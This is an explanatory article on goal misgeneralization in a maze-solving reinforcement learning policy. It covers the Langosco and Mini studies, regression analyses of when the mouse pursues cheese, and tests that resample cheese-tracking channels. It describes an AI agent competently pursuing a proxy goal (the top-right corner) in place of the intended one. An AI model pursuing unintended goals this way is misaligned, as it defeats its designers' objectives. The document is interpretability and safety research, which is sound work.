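# How a maze-solving reinforcement learning policy represents the cheese and the top-right corner

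## The maze task, the network and the failure it shows

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in situations unlike those in its training, but pursues something other than what its designers intended. In a well-known example from a simple game, a neural network was trained to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes walked past it towards the corner.

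Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the network and described the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) searched inside the network for the numbers that represent the cheese's position, and changed some of them to see whether the mouse would go elsewhere. They looked inside because behaviour can be misleading, since a mouse heading for the cheese takes nearly the same route in the training mazes as one heading for the corner.

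### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward, which is usually zero. Nobody shows the agent the right action, but a learning algorithm afterwards adjusts its parameters so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable and the others become less probable.

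Training produces a policy, a function from observations to probabilities over actions. In the maze, the observation is a picture and the actions are moves, and the program draws each move at random according to the probabilities. The reward shapes the parameters during training, but the finished policy does not receive it, so the policy can keep producing behavior that no longer leads to reward.

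### The maze

The game is one of sixteen in Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built to test whether agents learn a skill or only memorize levels (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A program generates each maze from a number called a seed. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and solid wall surrounds the smaller ones to fill a 25 by 25 grid. The mouse starts at the bottom left of the maze itself. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or, according to *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), after 500 steps. The agent sees the whole maze at every step, so it has nothing to remember.

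The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with separate cells and removes the walls between them in random order, skipping any wall whose two sides are already connected. Every cell is then reachable and there are no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. At a fork, one direction leads to the cheese and the others do not, so it is easy to tell what a move was aimed at.

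About half the layout is also the same in every maze of a given size. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a blog post on the same network, points out that when coordinates start at zero, squares with two even coordinates are always corridor and squares with two odd coordinates are always wall. The post raises the question of whether some of the tidy structure inside the network would survive in mazes without this regularity, and it may not.

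The policy earns a reward of +10 for reaching the cheese and nothing for anything else. Mini and colleagues give that figure, as does Alex Turner (TurnTrout), who supervised their study, in his post *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023). It also matches the maximum Maze score of 10 that Cobbe and colleagues list. The reward of 1 that Langosco and colleagues mention is for a separate toy gridworld. The exact number matters little because the training code rescaled rewards.

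### What went wrong when the cheese moved

In the ordinary game the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. Using an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, Langosco and colleagues kept it in the top-right corner throughout training, then tested the agent in mazes with the cheese placed at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. It could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it was heading for the wrong target.

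Langosco and colleagues define the failure in terms of two reward functions. The intended objective $R$ is the one used in training, here reaching the cheese. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent gets low reward on $R$ in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize some other reward $R'$, its behavioural objective. In a failure of capability, the agent does nothing sensible. For example, it might have memorized one sequence of moves and get stuck when the walls change. They think goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, since a competent agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one causes only accidents. Goal misgeneralization also differs from failures where designers reward the wrong thing. The maze reward correctly specifies what the designers wanted, and the misgeneralizing agent scores badly on it.

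"Appears to optimize" is vague, and the formal version of the definition tries to pin it down by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the path that the agent actually took. One explanation treats it as an agent with some goal, the other as a device, a mechanical rule from observations to actions that need not serve any goal:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

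Here $\eta$ is a prior, the weight that each goal or device has before anyone sees the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)>p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its paths in the new environment.

Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths they generated themselves in a 20 by 20 gridworld. For a path that leads efficiently to the goal's former location, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means a better fit), which gives a probability of 0.9999 that an agent produced it. For a path that wanders at random until it happens on a memorized route, the figures were 72 and 69, and the probability of an agent was 0.07. So the test separates the two failures in a case simple enough to compute.

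This approach has not settled anything about the maze network. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the sums soon become intractable in larger environments. For the maze, they argued from behaviour instead, proposing "navigate to the upper right corner" as a plausible $R'$ while allowing that other objectives might explain the same paths. Whether the network learned this objective is still disputed.

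They also give two conditions without which goal misgeneralization cannot arise:

1. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities. Otherwise it memorizes, and what fails later is its competence.
2. Some proxy $R'$ must go along with the intended objective in training and come apart from it in the new environment. Otherwise an agent that did well in training would have no wrong goal to follow.

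The modified maze meets both conditions, with thousands of different layouts to learn from and a corner that coincides with the cheese. These conditions don't guarantee that an agent will learn to go to the corner, because going to the cheese would also have earned full reward. Which of the two it learns depends on which is easier for the network and training algorithm to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended objective or earns reward more often. A fixed place at the top right is arguably simpler to learn than "wherever the cheese is", but the experiment shows only that the agent learned the proxy, not why.

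### Fifteen networks, and why the fifth

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks, numbered by $n$ from 1 to 15. For network $n$, they placed the cheese on a random open square among the top-right $n$ by $n$ squares of the maze, so for $n = 1$ it was always in the corner. Networks trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

Mini and colleagues mainly studied $n=5$ because the network misgeneralizes, it is large enough to be hard for a human to understand, and mazes are easy to visualize. These reasons would apply to several of the fifteen networks. A better reason is that the $n=5$ network would often have failed in training if it had ignored the cheese. With $n=1$, a mouse could ignore the cheese because walking to the corner always earned the reward. With $n=5$, in any maze of at least 5 by 5, nine of the 25 squares in the corner region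 are certain to be open, so the cheese has at least nine possible places and a mouse that always went to the extreme corner would often miss it. Yet the trained network reached the cheese in almost every training episode. It therefore almost certainly has some mechanism for locating cheese, but when the cheese is outside the corner region, that mechanism determines the mouse's route only some of the time. This makes the network more interesting to study than one that simply ignores cheese.

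A maze counts as in distribution for this network if the cheese is inside the corner region, and out of distribution otherwise. But the region covers the whole of a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 maze, so training included cheese in every part of these small mazes.

Each of the fifteen networks trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes, an average of 2,000 steps per maze. That many mazes provides plenty of variety by the benchmark's standard. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit badly to small sets of levels and needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform about as well on new levels as on old ones.

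The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains two outputs together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current position. After each batch of play, PPO raises the probability of moves that turned out better than the critic's estimate and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse, and it limits how much one update can change the policy. Langosco and colleagues list four workers, each running 64 games in parallel, with 256 steps of every game per batch. They discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese fifty steps away kept about 95 per cent of its value, and training favoured short routes only mildly.

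It seems unlikely that the network just needed more training. TurnTrout reports that training continued until the agent reliably reached the cheese, and when Ulisse Mini trained a new network in the same way, its average reward rose to the maximum of 10 and stayed there. Once the agent earns the maximum reward in mazes where the cheese is near the corner, more training on such mazes provides very little signal for changing the policy.

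### Inside the network

The policy receives the maze as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, made up of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A forward pass is one run of the computation from this image to the move probabilities, and every number computed along the way is an activation. Activations change with each image, while the network's 3.5 million parameters stay fixed after training.

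Most of the network's computation is convolution. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input grids, and each filter produces a new grid, called a channel, with one number for each position. Because a filter is the same at every position, when a pattern moves in the image, the response to it moves with it in the channel. A channel can therefore act as a rough map of where something is.

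The network stacks its convolutions in three IMPALA blocks, a design that takes its name from an earlier reinforcement learning system. Each block does the following:

- One convolution comes first, and then a pooling step that keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood and halves the side of the grid.
- Two residual blocks follow. Each applies two convolutions, with a step called a ReLU before each of them that turns negative numbers into zero, and then adds the result to whatever came in.

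That last operation is the residual addition. A residual block takes an input $x$, computes $F(x)$ with its convolutions, and outputs $x+F(x)$. The convolutions only have to supply a correction, and information already in $x$ carries through unless the correction cancels it. Each IMPALA block has five convolutions, which accounts for the network's fifteen convolutional layers.

After the third block, the network flattens its grids into a single list of numbers and feeds them through a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. Two final layers then give the move probabilities and the critic's estimate. Before the fully connected layer, each convolution moves information only a short way, as Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) stress in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that preceded the paper. Halfway through the network,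 most activations depend only on their own part of the maze. The original IMPALA design also had a recurrent part, a form of memory, but Langosco and colleagues left it out. The network therefore keeps nothing from one step to the next, and the same image always gives the same move probabilities.

The most important layer in what follows is about halfway through the network, just after the residual addition in the first residual block of the second IMPALA block. It is named `embedder.block2.res1.resadd_out` in the code. By this point, two pooling steps have reduced the grid from 64 by 64 to 16 by 16, and there are 128 channels, so the layer has 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 activations. Its cells do not line up with the squares of the maze, because each cell covers a patch about one and a half squares wide on a 25 by 25 board. A maze square can therefore be matched only to the nearest cell.

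The network has fifteen outputs because all Procgen games share an interface of fifteen actions, but in the maze the agent can only move in four directions or stand still. Three outputs mean left, three mean right, one means up, one means down, and the remaining seven mean standing still. The probability of a move is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs.

### Drawing the policy as arrows

Watching the mouse run is a poor way to learn what the policy does, because each run is a random draw and covers a single route. Mini proposed drawing a vector field instead. One places the mouse on every open square of a maze in turn, runs a forward pass for each, and draws an arrow with the components

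$$x = p(\text{right})-p(\text{left}), \qquad y = p(\text{up})-p(\text{down}).$$

If the policy gives right a probability of 0.7, left 0.1, up 0.03, down 0.07 and standing still 0.1, the arrow is (0.6, −0.04), which is fairly long and points almost straight to the right. The policy has no memory, so its probabilities at a square do not depend on how the mouse got there, and one picture covers every route through the maze. Drawing the field before and after a change to the network and subtracting one from the other shows what the change does.

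The arrows lose some information about the policy. Five probabilities that sum to one can vary in four independent ways and an arrow in only two, so quite different policies can produce the same arrow. An arrow of length zero may mean that the mouse stands still, that all five moves are equally likely, or that it goes left half the time and right the other half. This last case is a problem at a fork with the cheese to the left and the corner to the right, because a policy split evenly between them looks the same as one that stands still or moves at random.

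The arrows also don't show how often the mouse would visit a square, or how small chances of a wrong turn add up over a long corridor. Turner and colleagues chose their published examples to show competent pursuit of both the cheese and the corner. They warn that this gives a somewhat slanted view, since in many test mazes the network just goes to the cheese. In a few it ends up at neither. In the maze with seed 0, which they use repeatedly as an example, the arrows converge on the right-hand side, well below the corner region. For some time the researchers dismissed such cases as exceptions.

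## Predicting when the policy goes to the cheese

A vector field shows only what the policy would do in one maze. To find out how often the mouse gets the cheese and what its choice depends on, Mini and colleagues ran the policy in thousands of random mazes and tried to predict each outcome from a few measurements of the maze. They didn't need access to the inside of the network.

### Mazes that force a choice

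In many mazes, the cheese lies on the path from the start to the top-right corner. The mouse reaches the cheese and the episode ends whether it was heading for the cheese or the corner, so these mazes can't be used to distinguish the two. A useful maze has a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. Because the mazes have no loops, each has at most one decision square, and every move before it belongs to both routes.

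Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 different seeds at random between zero and one million and recorded one run of the policy in each maze. They excluded mazes without a decision square. They also excluded mazes with the cheese in the corner region, because they wanted to test behaviour out of distribution and because the cheese in such mazes is probably only a few steps from the fork. That left 5,239 runs, none in 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 mazes, because the corner region fills those mazes.

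The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these runs, even though the cheese was off the route to the corner and outside the region where it lay in training. This figure is also the baseline for any prediction, because always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

The mouse sometimes reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. The policy also draws its moves at random, and each maze contributes only one run. In a maze where the mouse gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time, even the best possible prediction would be wrong in 30 per cent of runs, so no set of measurements could bring the accuracy to 100 per cent.

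### Eleven measurements and a regression

From watching videos, the researchers suspected that the mouse goes for the cheese more readily when the cheese is close to the decision square, and when either of them is close to the top right. They measured closeness in two ways: walking distance, the number of steps along the corridors, and straight-line distance, which ignores the walls. They took both distances for five pairs of places:

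- the cheese and the decision square
- the cheese and the top-right square
- the cheese and the corner region
- the decision square and the top-right square
- the decision square and the corner region

The eleventh feature is the cheese's straight-line distance from the bottom-left corner of the full 25 by 25 grid. This is a cruder measure of how close the cheese is to the top right, but it uses only the cheese's position in the image, which is directly available to the network. The network would have to compute the location of the maze's top-right square, which varies from maze to maze.

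Logistic regression turns such features into a probability $p$ that the mouse gets the cheese:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k$$

Here $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. A negative coefficient $b_j$ means that the policy is less likely to go to the cheese as the feature $x_j$ grows and the other features stay the same. Mini and colleagues used $\ell_1$-regularized logistic regression, which adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_j|b_j|$ during fitting. The penalty shrinks the coefficients and sets some to exactly zero. They fitted the model on a random 80 per cent of the mazes, measured its accuracy on the remaining 20 per cent, and repeated this with new splits.

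Six of the eleven features beat the baseline when used alone, all with negative coefficients. The other five scored between 70.8 and 71.3 per cent, slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". These were the four distances from the decision square to the top right and the position of the cheese in the full grid.

### When features overlap

The six useful features measure overlapping things, so a regression on all of them is hard to interpret, a problem called multicollinearity. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, the data contain little information about which one matters, and weight can shift from one to the other with almost no change in the regression's predictions.

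The variance inflation factor (VIF) is a common measure of multicollinearity. For feature $j$ it is $1/(1-R_j^2)$, where $R_j^2$ is the share of that feature's variance that the other features predict. A VIF above 4 is a usual warning sign.

| Feature | Accuracy alone | VIF | Coefficient with all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to corner region | 77.5% | 107.52 | 0.282 |
| Straight line, cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | 107.96 | −2.522 |
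| Straight line, cheese to decision square | 76.1% | 5.16 | −0.523 |
| Steps, cheese to decision square | 75.4% | 5.43 | −1.200 |
| Steps, cheese to corner region | 73.5% | 8.01 | −0.003 |
| Steps, cheese to top-right square | 73.2% | 7.88 | 1.142 |

A VIF of 108 means that the other features predict about 99 per cent of a feature's variance, and that its coefficient's standard error is about ten times what it would be without the overlap. The overlap is high because the distance to the top-right square and the distance to the region around it are nearly equal. One has a large negative coefficient here and the other a small positive one, although each coefficient is negative when its feature is used alone. The positive coefficient therefore doesn't show that the mouse is more likely to go to cheese far from the corner region.

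The post *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023) is the source of much of this analysis. Peli and Alex, as Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner call themselves there, looked for features whose coefficients keep their sign. They fitted all six features on 2,000 random splits of the data, and three came through with the negative sign they had on their own: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and both distances from the cheese to the decision square. (The paper prints the straight-line coefficient for the decision square as +0.523, which must be a slip, because the post has −0.523 and the paper also counts it among the stable ones.)

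Repeating the fit 2,000 times is a weaker test than it sounds, because any two of the random training sets share about 80 per cent of their mazes. A chance pattern in the sample would turn up in nearly all of the fits. Peli and Alex also fitted 200 random subsets of the features. The paper reports no sign flips among the three stable features, while the post mentions "a few" for the distance from the cheese to the top-right square. A second batch of 10,000 runs is a better check, and it gave the same pattern of stable and unstable signs.

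### What three features predict

With only the three stable features, the regression predicts 82.4 per cent of held-out outcomes correctly and makes just over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy's choice of goal depends on context and is not random. The three features do not contribute equally to the regression's accuracy.

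| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese-to-corner distance | 75.9% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Cheese-to-corner distance only | 77.3% |

Most of the gain depends on how far the cheese is from the corner. Removing either of the two distances between the decision square and the cheese lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, but removing both lowers it by five. The two distances are correlated at 0.886, so either can largely replace the other. The regression is therefore good evidence that some kind of closeness between the cheese and the decision square matters, but poor evidence about which kind.

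Experiments provide better evidence for the effect of walking distance. Peli and Alex edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk from the decision square to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, and this reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move, not whether the mouse reached the cheese. This matters because a longer walk gives a randomly moving mouse more chances to take a wrong turn, which would lower its success rate even if distance had no effect on its choice at the decision square.

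### A puzzling positive sign

For an earlier version of the analysis, published in their first blog post, Mini and colleagues fitted all eleven features together and kept the four whose removal noticeably hurt accuracy. These four predicted 83.3 per cent of held-out outcomes, against 69.1 per cent for always guessing "cheese" in that data. Three were the stable features above, and the fourth was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region. Its coefficient was +1.326, so the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was far from the corner. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a decision square near the corner looks more like training, and when fitted alone, the feature did have a negative coefficient.

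Dan Braun warned in a comment that when features are correlated, even the sign of a coefficient may be misleading. After further tests, Peli and Alex judged that the positive sign was a statistical artefact and left the feature out.

That verdict may have been too quick. A reader of the first post suggested that the mouse might simply favour whichever goal takes less effort to reach, in which case a distant corner would make the cheese more attractive. The geometry of the mazes gives this some support. Without loops, the path from the cheese to the top-right square always passes through the decision square, so

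$$\text{steps}(\text{cheese},\text{corner})=\text{steps}(\text{cheese},\text{fork})+\text{steps}(\text{fork},\text{corner}).$$

Once a regression includes the steps from the fork to the cheese, including the steps from the cheese to the corner adds only the distance from the fork to the corner. The coefficient of +1.142 in the table of six features is therefore the same finding as the puzzling +1.326.

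Peli and Alex's other fits agree with this reading. When they added the number of steps from the cheese to the corner to the three stable features, accuracy rose from 82.4 to 84.1 per cent, and the new coefficient was +1.099. When they also added the straight-line distance from the fork to the corner region, its coefficient was +1.239, the coefficient for steps fell to 0.038, and accuracy rose only to 84.5 per cent. They were reluctant to interpret features whose gains don't add up and whose signs flip. But the gains would fail to add up in this way if both features measured how far the fork is from the corner. A sign can also legitimately change when a regression starts to control for something else, here the cheese's distance from the corner. The 1.7-point gain from adding the steps is also larger than the loss from dropping either of the fork-to-cheese distances they kept. There is still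 no experiment that moves the fork away from the corner and leaves everything else unchanged.

### From coefficients to odds

The regression on the three stable features has these coefficients:

| Term | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to top-right square | −1.405 |
| Steps, cheese to decision square | −0.577 |
| Straight line, cheese to decision square | −0.516 |
| Intercept | 1.355 |

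The features cannot be raw distances, so the −0.577 is not the effect of one more step. In a maze with the cheese 10 squares from the corner, and 10 steps and 7 squares from the fork, raw distances would give log-odds of 1.355 − 14.05 − 5.77 − 3.61, or about −22. The chance of getting the cheese would then be less than one in a billion, but the mouse gets it in 71.4 per cent of runs.

The numbers fit standardized features, where each distance is measured from its mean and divided by its standard deviation. The intercept then gives the odds of reaching the cheese in a maze with average distances, which are $e^{1.355}=3.9$, a probability of 79 per cent. The overall success rate should be lower, because variation between mazes pulls the average probability towards one half. If the standardized features are roughly normal and the cheese-to-corner distance is independent of the other two, the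 coefficients imply an overall rate of about 71 per cent, very close to the actual rate.

On that assumption, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of steps to the cheese multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.577}=0.56$. For the average maze, the odds fall from 3.9 to 2.2 and the probability from 79 to 69 per cent. The same increase in the cheese-to-corner distance multiplies the odds by 0.25 and lowers the probability to 49 per cent. Mini and colleagues caution against relying on the sizes of the coefficients. This is good advice for the two overlapping distances, because the number of steps is rarely one standard deviation higher when the straight-line distance is unchanged.

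### Four squares near the corner, two squares far from it

A pair of mazes in the first blog post illustrates how strongly the cheese's distance from the corner matters. In one, the cheese is on the right-hand side, and the mouse leaves its route to the top-right corner and walks four squares to get it. In the other, the cheese is near the start at the bottom left, only two squares off the route, and the mouse goes past it. The ignored cheese is also closer to the route in a straight line, at 2 squares compared with about 2.8. Mini and colleagues picked these mazes as an example, and the two differ in more than the position of the cheese, so the pair adds little evidence to the statistics.

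The team posted broader evidence in the comments, a plot of success rates over 10,000 random mazes with decision squares. The mouse always got the cheese when it was inside the corner region, and got it less often the farther the cheese was from that region. The relationship was not linear, so a regression with a single linear term for this distance cannot capture it.

One reader found the effect surprising, since a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in the image. But the fully connected layer near the end of the network has separate weights for each position, so the policy can treat cheese differently depending on where it is. The effect may also come partly from channels that indicate the way to the cheese when it is in the corner region, and often the way to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

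### Does straight-line distance matter?

The most disputed result is that the mouse is more likely to go to cheese that is close to the fork in a straight line, even after controlling for walking distance. The mouse cannot walk through walls, so a good planner has no use for straight-line distance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a similar maze in which an optimal policy follows any shortest path to the cheese. A planner that also values the corner has no use for straight-line distance either. If it discounts by a factor $\gamma$ per step, it compares $\gamma^{a}V_{\text{cheese}}$ with $\gamma^{b}V_{\text{corner}}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of steps to the cheese and the corner, and the $V$s are fixed values.

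A planner of this kind would factor in walking distance, but the discount used in training is so mild that walking distance would hardly affect its choices unless the planner valued the two goals almost equally. The clear effect of walking distance therefore fits poorly with this simple model of the policy, whatever one concludes about straight-line distance.

Some evidence supports the straight-line effect. Turner proposed testing for it before the project began, so the idea did not come from the project's data. The coefficient for straight-line distance stayed negative in the repeated fits, and removing this variable reduced accuracy slightly more than removing walking distance, whose influence the maze edits independently support.

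But dropping straight-line distance lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a validation set of 1,048. In the second batch of 10,000 runs, Peli and Alex found no loss from dropping it, and they called this their biggest source of doubt. Mazes that change only the straight-line distance are hard to make, and their few attempts gave mixed results. Straight-line distance could also be a proxy for something missing from the model. For example, if the true effect of walking distance is nonlinear, straight-line distance can improve the fit because the two have a correlation of 0.886, even if straight-line distance has no influence of its own.

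Turner later said that he would not have made this a headline result of the first post. The paper's main text nevertheless describes the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual proximity. The more cautious description in its appendix is better justified.

The other networks that Langosco and colleagues trained give mixed support. Mini and colleagues fitted the same three features for networks 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out networks 1 and 2, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

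| Network $n$ | Straight line, cheese to corner | Steps, fork to cheese | Straight line, fork to cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.935 | −0.681 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −1.438 | −0.276 | −0.476 |
| 5 | −1.278 | −0.348 | −0.745 |
| 6 | −1.361 | −1.606 | −0.324 |
| 7 | −1.670 | −1.087 | −0.208 |
| 8 | −1.833 | −0.759 | −0.606 |
| 9 | −1.943 | −0.933 | −0.112 |
| 10 | −2.075 | −1.051 | −0.040 |
| 11 | −1.212 | −1.102 | 0.000 |
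| 12 | −1.732 | −0.860 | 0.000 |
| 13 | −2.286 | −1.002 | −0.045 |
| 14 | −1.394 | −0.743 | 0.150 |
| 15 | −1.726 | −0.663 | −0.402 |

Walking distance and cheese-to-corner distance have negative coefficients in all thirteen networks. The coefficient for straight-line distance from fork to cheese is zero for $n=3$, 11 and 12, close to zero for two other networks, and positive for $n=14$. It is most negative for $n=5$, the network in which the researchers first reported the effect.

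The row for $n=5$ also shows that the split between the two fork-to-cheese distances means little. Their coefficients were −0.577 and −0.516 in the larger sample and are −0.348 and −0.745 here. Both pairs add up to −1.093. The exact match is luck, but the coefficients of overlapping features tend to have a stable total and an arbitrary split.

For the same reason, the zeros don't prove that straight-line distance has no effect in those networks. The $\ell_1$ penalty often keeps one of two correlated features and drops the other, and 550 mazes is a small sample for telling them apart. Each value of $n$ also has only one network, so a difference between two rows may come from the size of the training region or from randomness in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version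 of the maze to study whether agents follow an object's colour or its shape, but nobody has done the same for straight-line distance.

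## Finding and testing the channels that track the cheese

Since the position of the cheese affects the mouse's choice, the network must represent that position somewhere. Mini and colleagues searched for it among the 128 channels of the layer halfway through the network. They found one channel that tracks the cheese, then ten more, and tested all eleven by replacing their activations with those from other mazes.

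### Moving the cheese and watching the activations

Ulisse Mini had built a graphical maze editor, and Alex Turner had built a display of the network's activations that updated with every edit. Peli Grietzer went through the channels whose activations depended on whether the maze contained cheese. Channel 55 had positive values at the cheese, normally around 0.6, and negative values elsewhere, usually around −0.2. Moving the cheese left moved the positive values left too.

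This is better evidence than a comparison of different mazes, because only the cheese changes. The walls, the mouse and the top-right corner stay where they are, so none of them can explain why the positive values moved.

Grietzer and Turner then looked through all 128 channels and judged by eye that eleven follow the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They give no numerical criterion, such as how often a channel's largest value must fall on the cheese. Mini and colleagues call the representation redundant because the same position appears in several channels.

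### From a maze square to a cell in the channel

Checking that a positive value really is at the cheese takes a small conversion, because the board has 25 by 25 squares and the channel 16 by 16 cells. Mini and colleagues map one grid onto the other linearly. If columns are numbered from zero, the centre of column $c$ is $c+0.5$ squares from the left edge, so it falls in cell column

$$k=\left\lfloor \tfrac{16}{25}\,(c+0.5)\right\rfloor,$$

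where the brackets mean rounding down. The same formula works for rows.

In a 13 by 13 maze with six squares of padding on every side, cheese in column 12 and row 2 of the maze, counting from the bottom left, is in column 18 and row 8 of the full board. The formula gives 0.64 × 18.5 = 11.84 for the column and 0.64 × 8.5 = 5.44 for the row, so the cheese falls in cell column 11 and cell row 5. (Image arrays usually count rows from the top, which would make it row 10.) Cheese one square further left gives 0.64 × 17.5 = 11.2 and falls in the same cell, so the position of the largest value can't always separate neighbouring squares.

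By this layer, cheese in the top-left corner of the image can also affect a 5 by 5 block of cells in a channel, and cheese in the middle can affect a 10 by 10 block. The cheese cannot affect the remaining cells, which number at least 156 of the 256. Their values depend on what is in their own part of the maze.

### What the hypothesis claims

Mini and colleagues hypothesise that the eleven channels are some function $f$ of the cheese's position in the image, the other 117 channels are some function $g$ of the whole image, and the move probabilities depend on both sets of channels. If this is right, the walls and the mouse don't affect what the eleven channels contribute to the policy's behaviour.

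"Position" here means absolute position in the image. The square at column 18, row 18 of the board is the top-right corner of a 13 by 13 maze, but it is well short of the corner in a 25 by 25 maze. Under the hypothesis, cheese on that square is the same input in both mazes.

Taken literally, the hypothesis would be false if even one distant cell changed with the walls around it. The version worth testing is that any such changes don't affect behaviour, because the rest of the network doesn't use them.

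### Resampling as a test

The test comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research for checking explanations of neural networks. The method swaps activations that an explanation implies are interchangeable and checks whether the network still behaves the same. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a part of a network that only detects whether a number is even. Its activation for one even number should work just as well for another.

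For the maze network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a target maze and compute the move probabilities with the mouse on each open square.
2. Generate another maze from a random seed, with its cheese at the same place in the image.
3. Run a forward pass on this other maze and store the activations of the eleven channels.
4. Run the target maze again for each mouse position, but stop at the chosen layer and overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values.
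5. Finish each forward pass as usual and compare the new move probabilities with the old ones.

If the hypothesis is exactly right, nothing should change. The stored values come from one forward pass and are reused for every mouse position, so the test covers the mouse's position as well as the walls.

A channel that had no effect on the policy would also pass this test, so Mini and colleagues repeat the procedure with the cheese somewhere else in the second maze. The policy should now change, acting roughly as if the cheese were in the new place.

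Setting a channel to zero is another way to test it, but Redwood Research argue that this measures something different from resampling. The network may rely on a channel having its usual range of values even if those values carry no useful information about the particular input. Zeroing removes both the range and the information, and it can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, whereas resampling uses values that the channel actually takes.

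Mazes suit causal scrubbing unusually well because the method needs other inputs that share exactly the property in question. Such inputs can be hard to find in ordinary text, but a maze generator can produce as many mazes as needed with cheese on a given square.

### Results at the decision square

Mini and colleagues checked in 200 mazes whether resampling changed the most probable move at the decision square. Resampling changed the move in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the second maze was elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Chance could shift these figures by a few percentage points, far too little to explain the gap.

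Even if the hypothesis were exactly correct, it would not predict a change in every case. The new cheese position may be on the same side of the fork as the old one, and a mouse that was already heading for the corner may ignore the new one too. The other 117 channels also still come from the target maze, with its real cheese.

The individual examples are consistent with this. When the activations come from a maze with cheese near the top right, the policy usually heads to that location, but if the cheese was at the bottom right, it mostly goes to the top-right corner instead. The policy also often goes to that corner when real cheese is far from it.

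The 11 per cent is harder to interpret. It shows that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position, but not how much, since a tiny change can reverse the order of two moves with nearly equal probabilities. Mini and colleagues also report no control channels for this test, so we can't tell how often resampling eleven arbitrary channels would change the most probable move.

### Results averaged over the maze

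The other test does have a control. For each of the first 30 maze seeds, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in move probabilities across all open squares. They then repeated this with eleven channels chosen at random from the remaining 117.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

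The measure is the total variation distance between the old probabilities $\pi$ and the new ones $\pi'$, averaged over the set $S$ of open squares:

$$D=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\right|$$

(The paper also describes it as an average absolute difference. For five moves, that would be two fifths of this distance, but it would scale all four figures equally.)

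The position of the cheese matters when the cheese-tracking channels are resampled and hardly matters for the others, as the hypothesis predicts. But the hypothesis also predicts that resampling the cheese-tracking channels should have almost no effect when the cheese stays in the same place. The measured change was 0.88, about 70 per cent of the change from random resampling. This exceeds the control's 0.60, although the hypothesis makes no claim about the control channels. In their first post, Mini and colleagues report that Turner found these results somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true.

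Someone repeating this test should also check how the second maze is chosen, because the steps listed in the paper generate new mazes separately for each channel. In the random condition, the eleven channels could then mark eleven different cheese positions at once, which might make the 1.26 lower than it would be if they all marked the same position.

### The replies to the weak result

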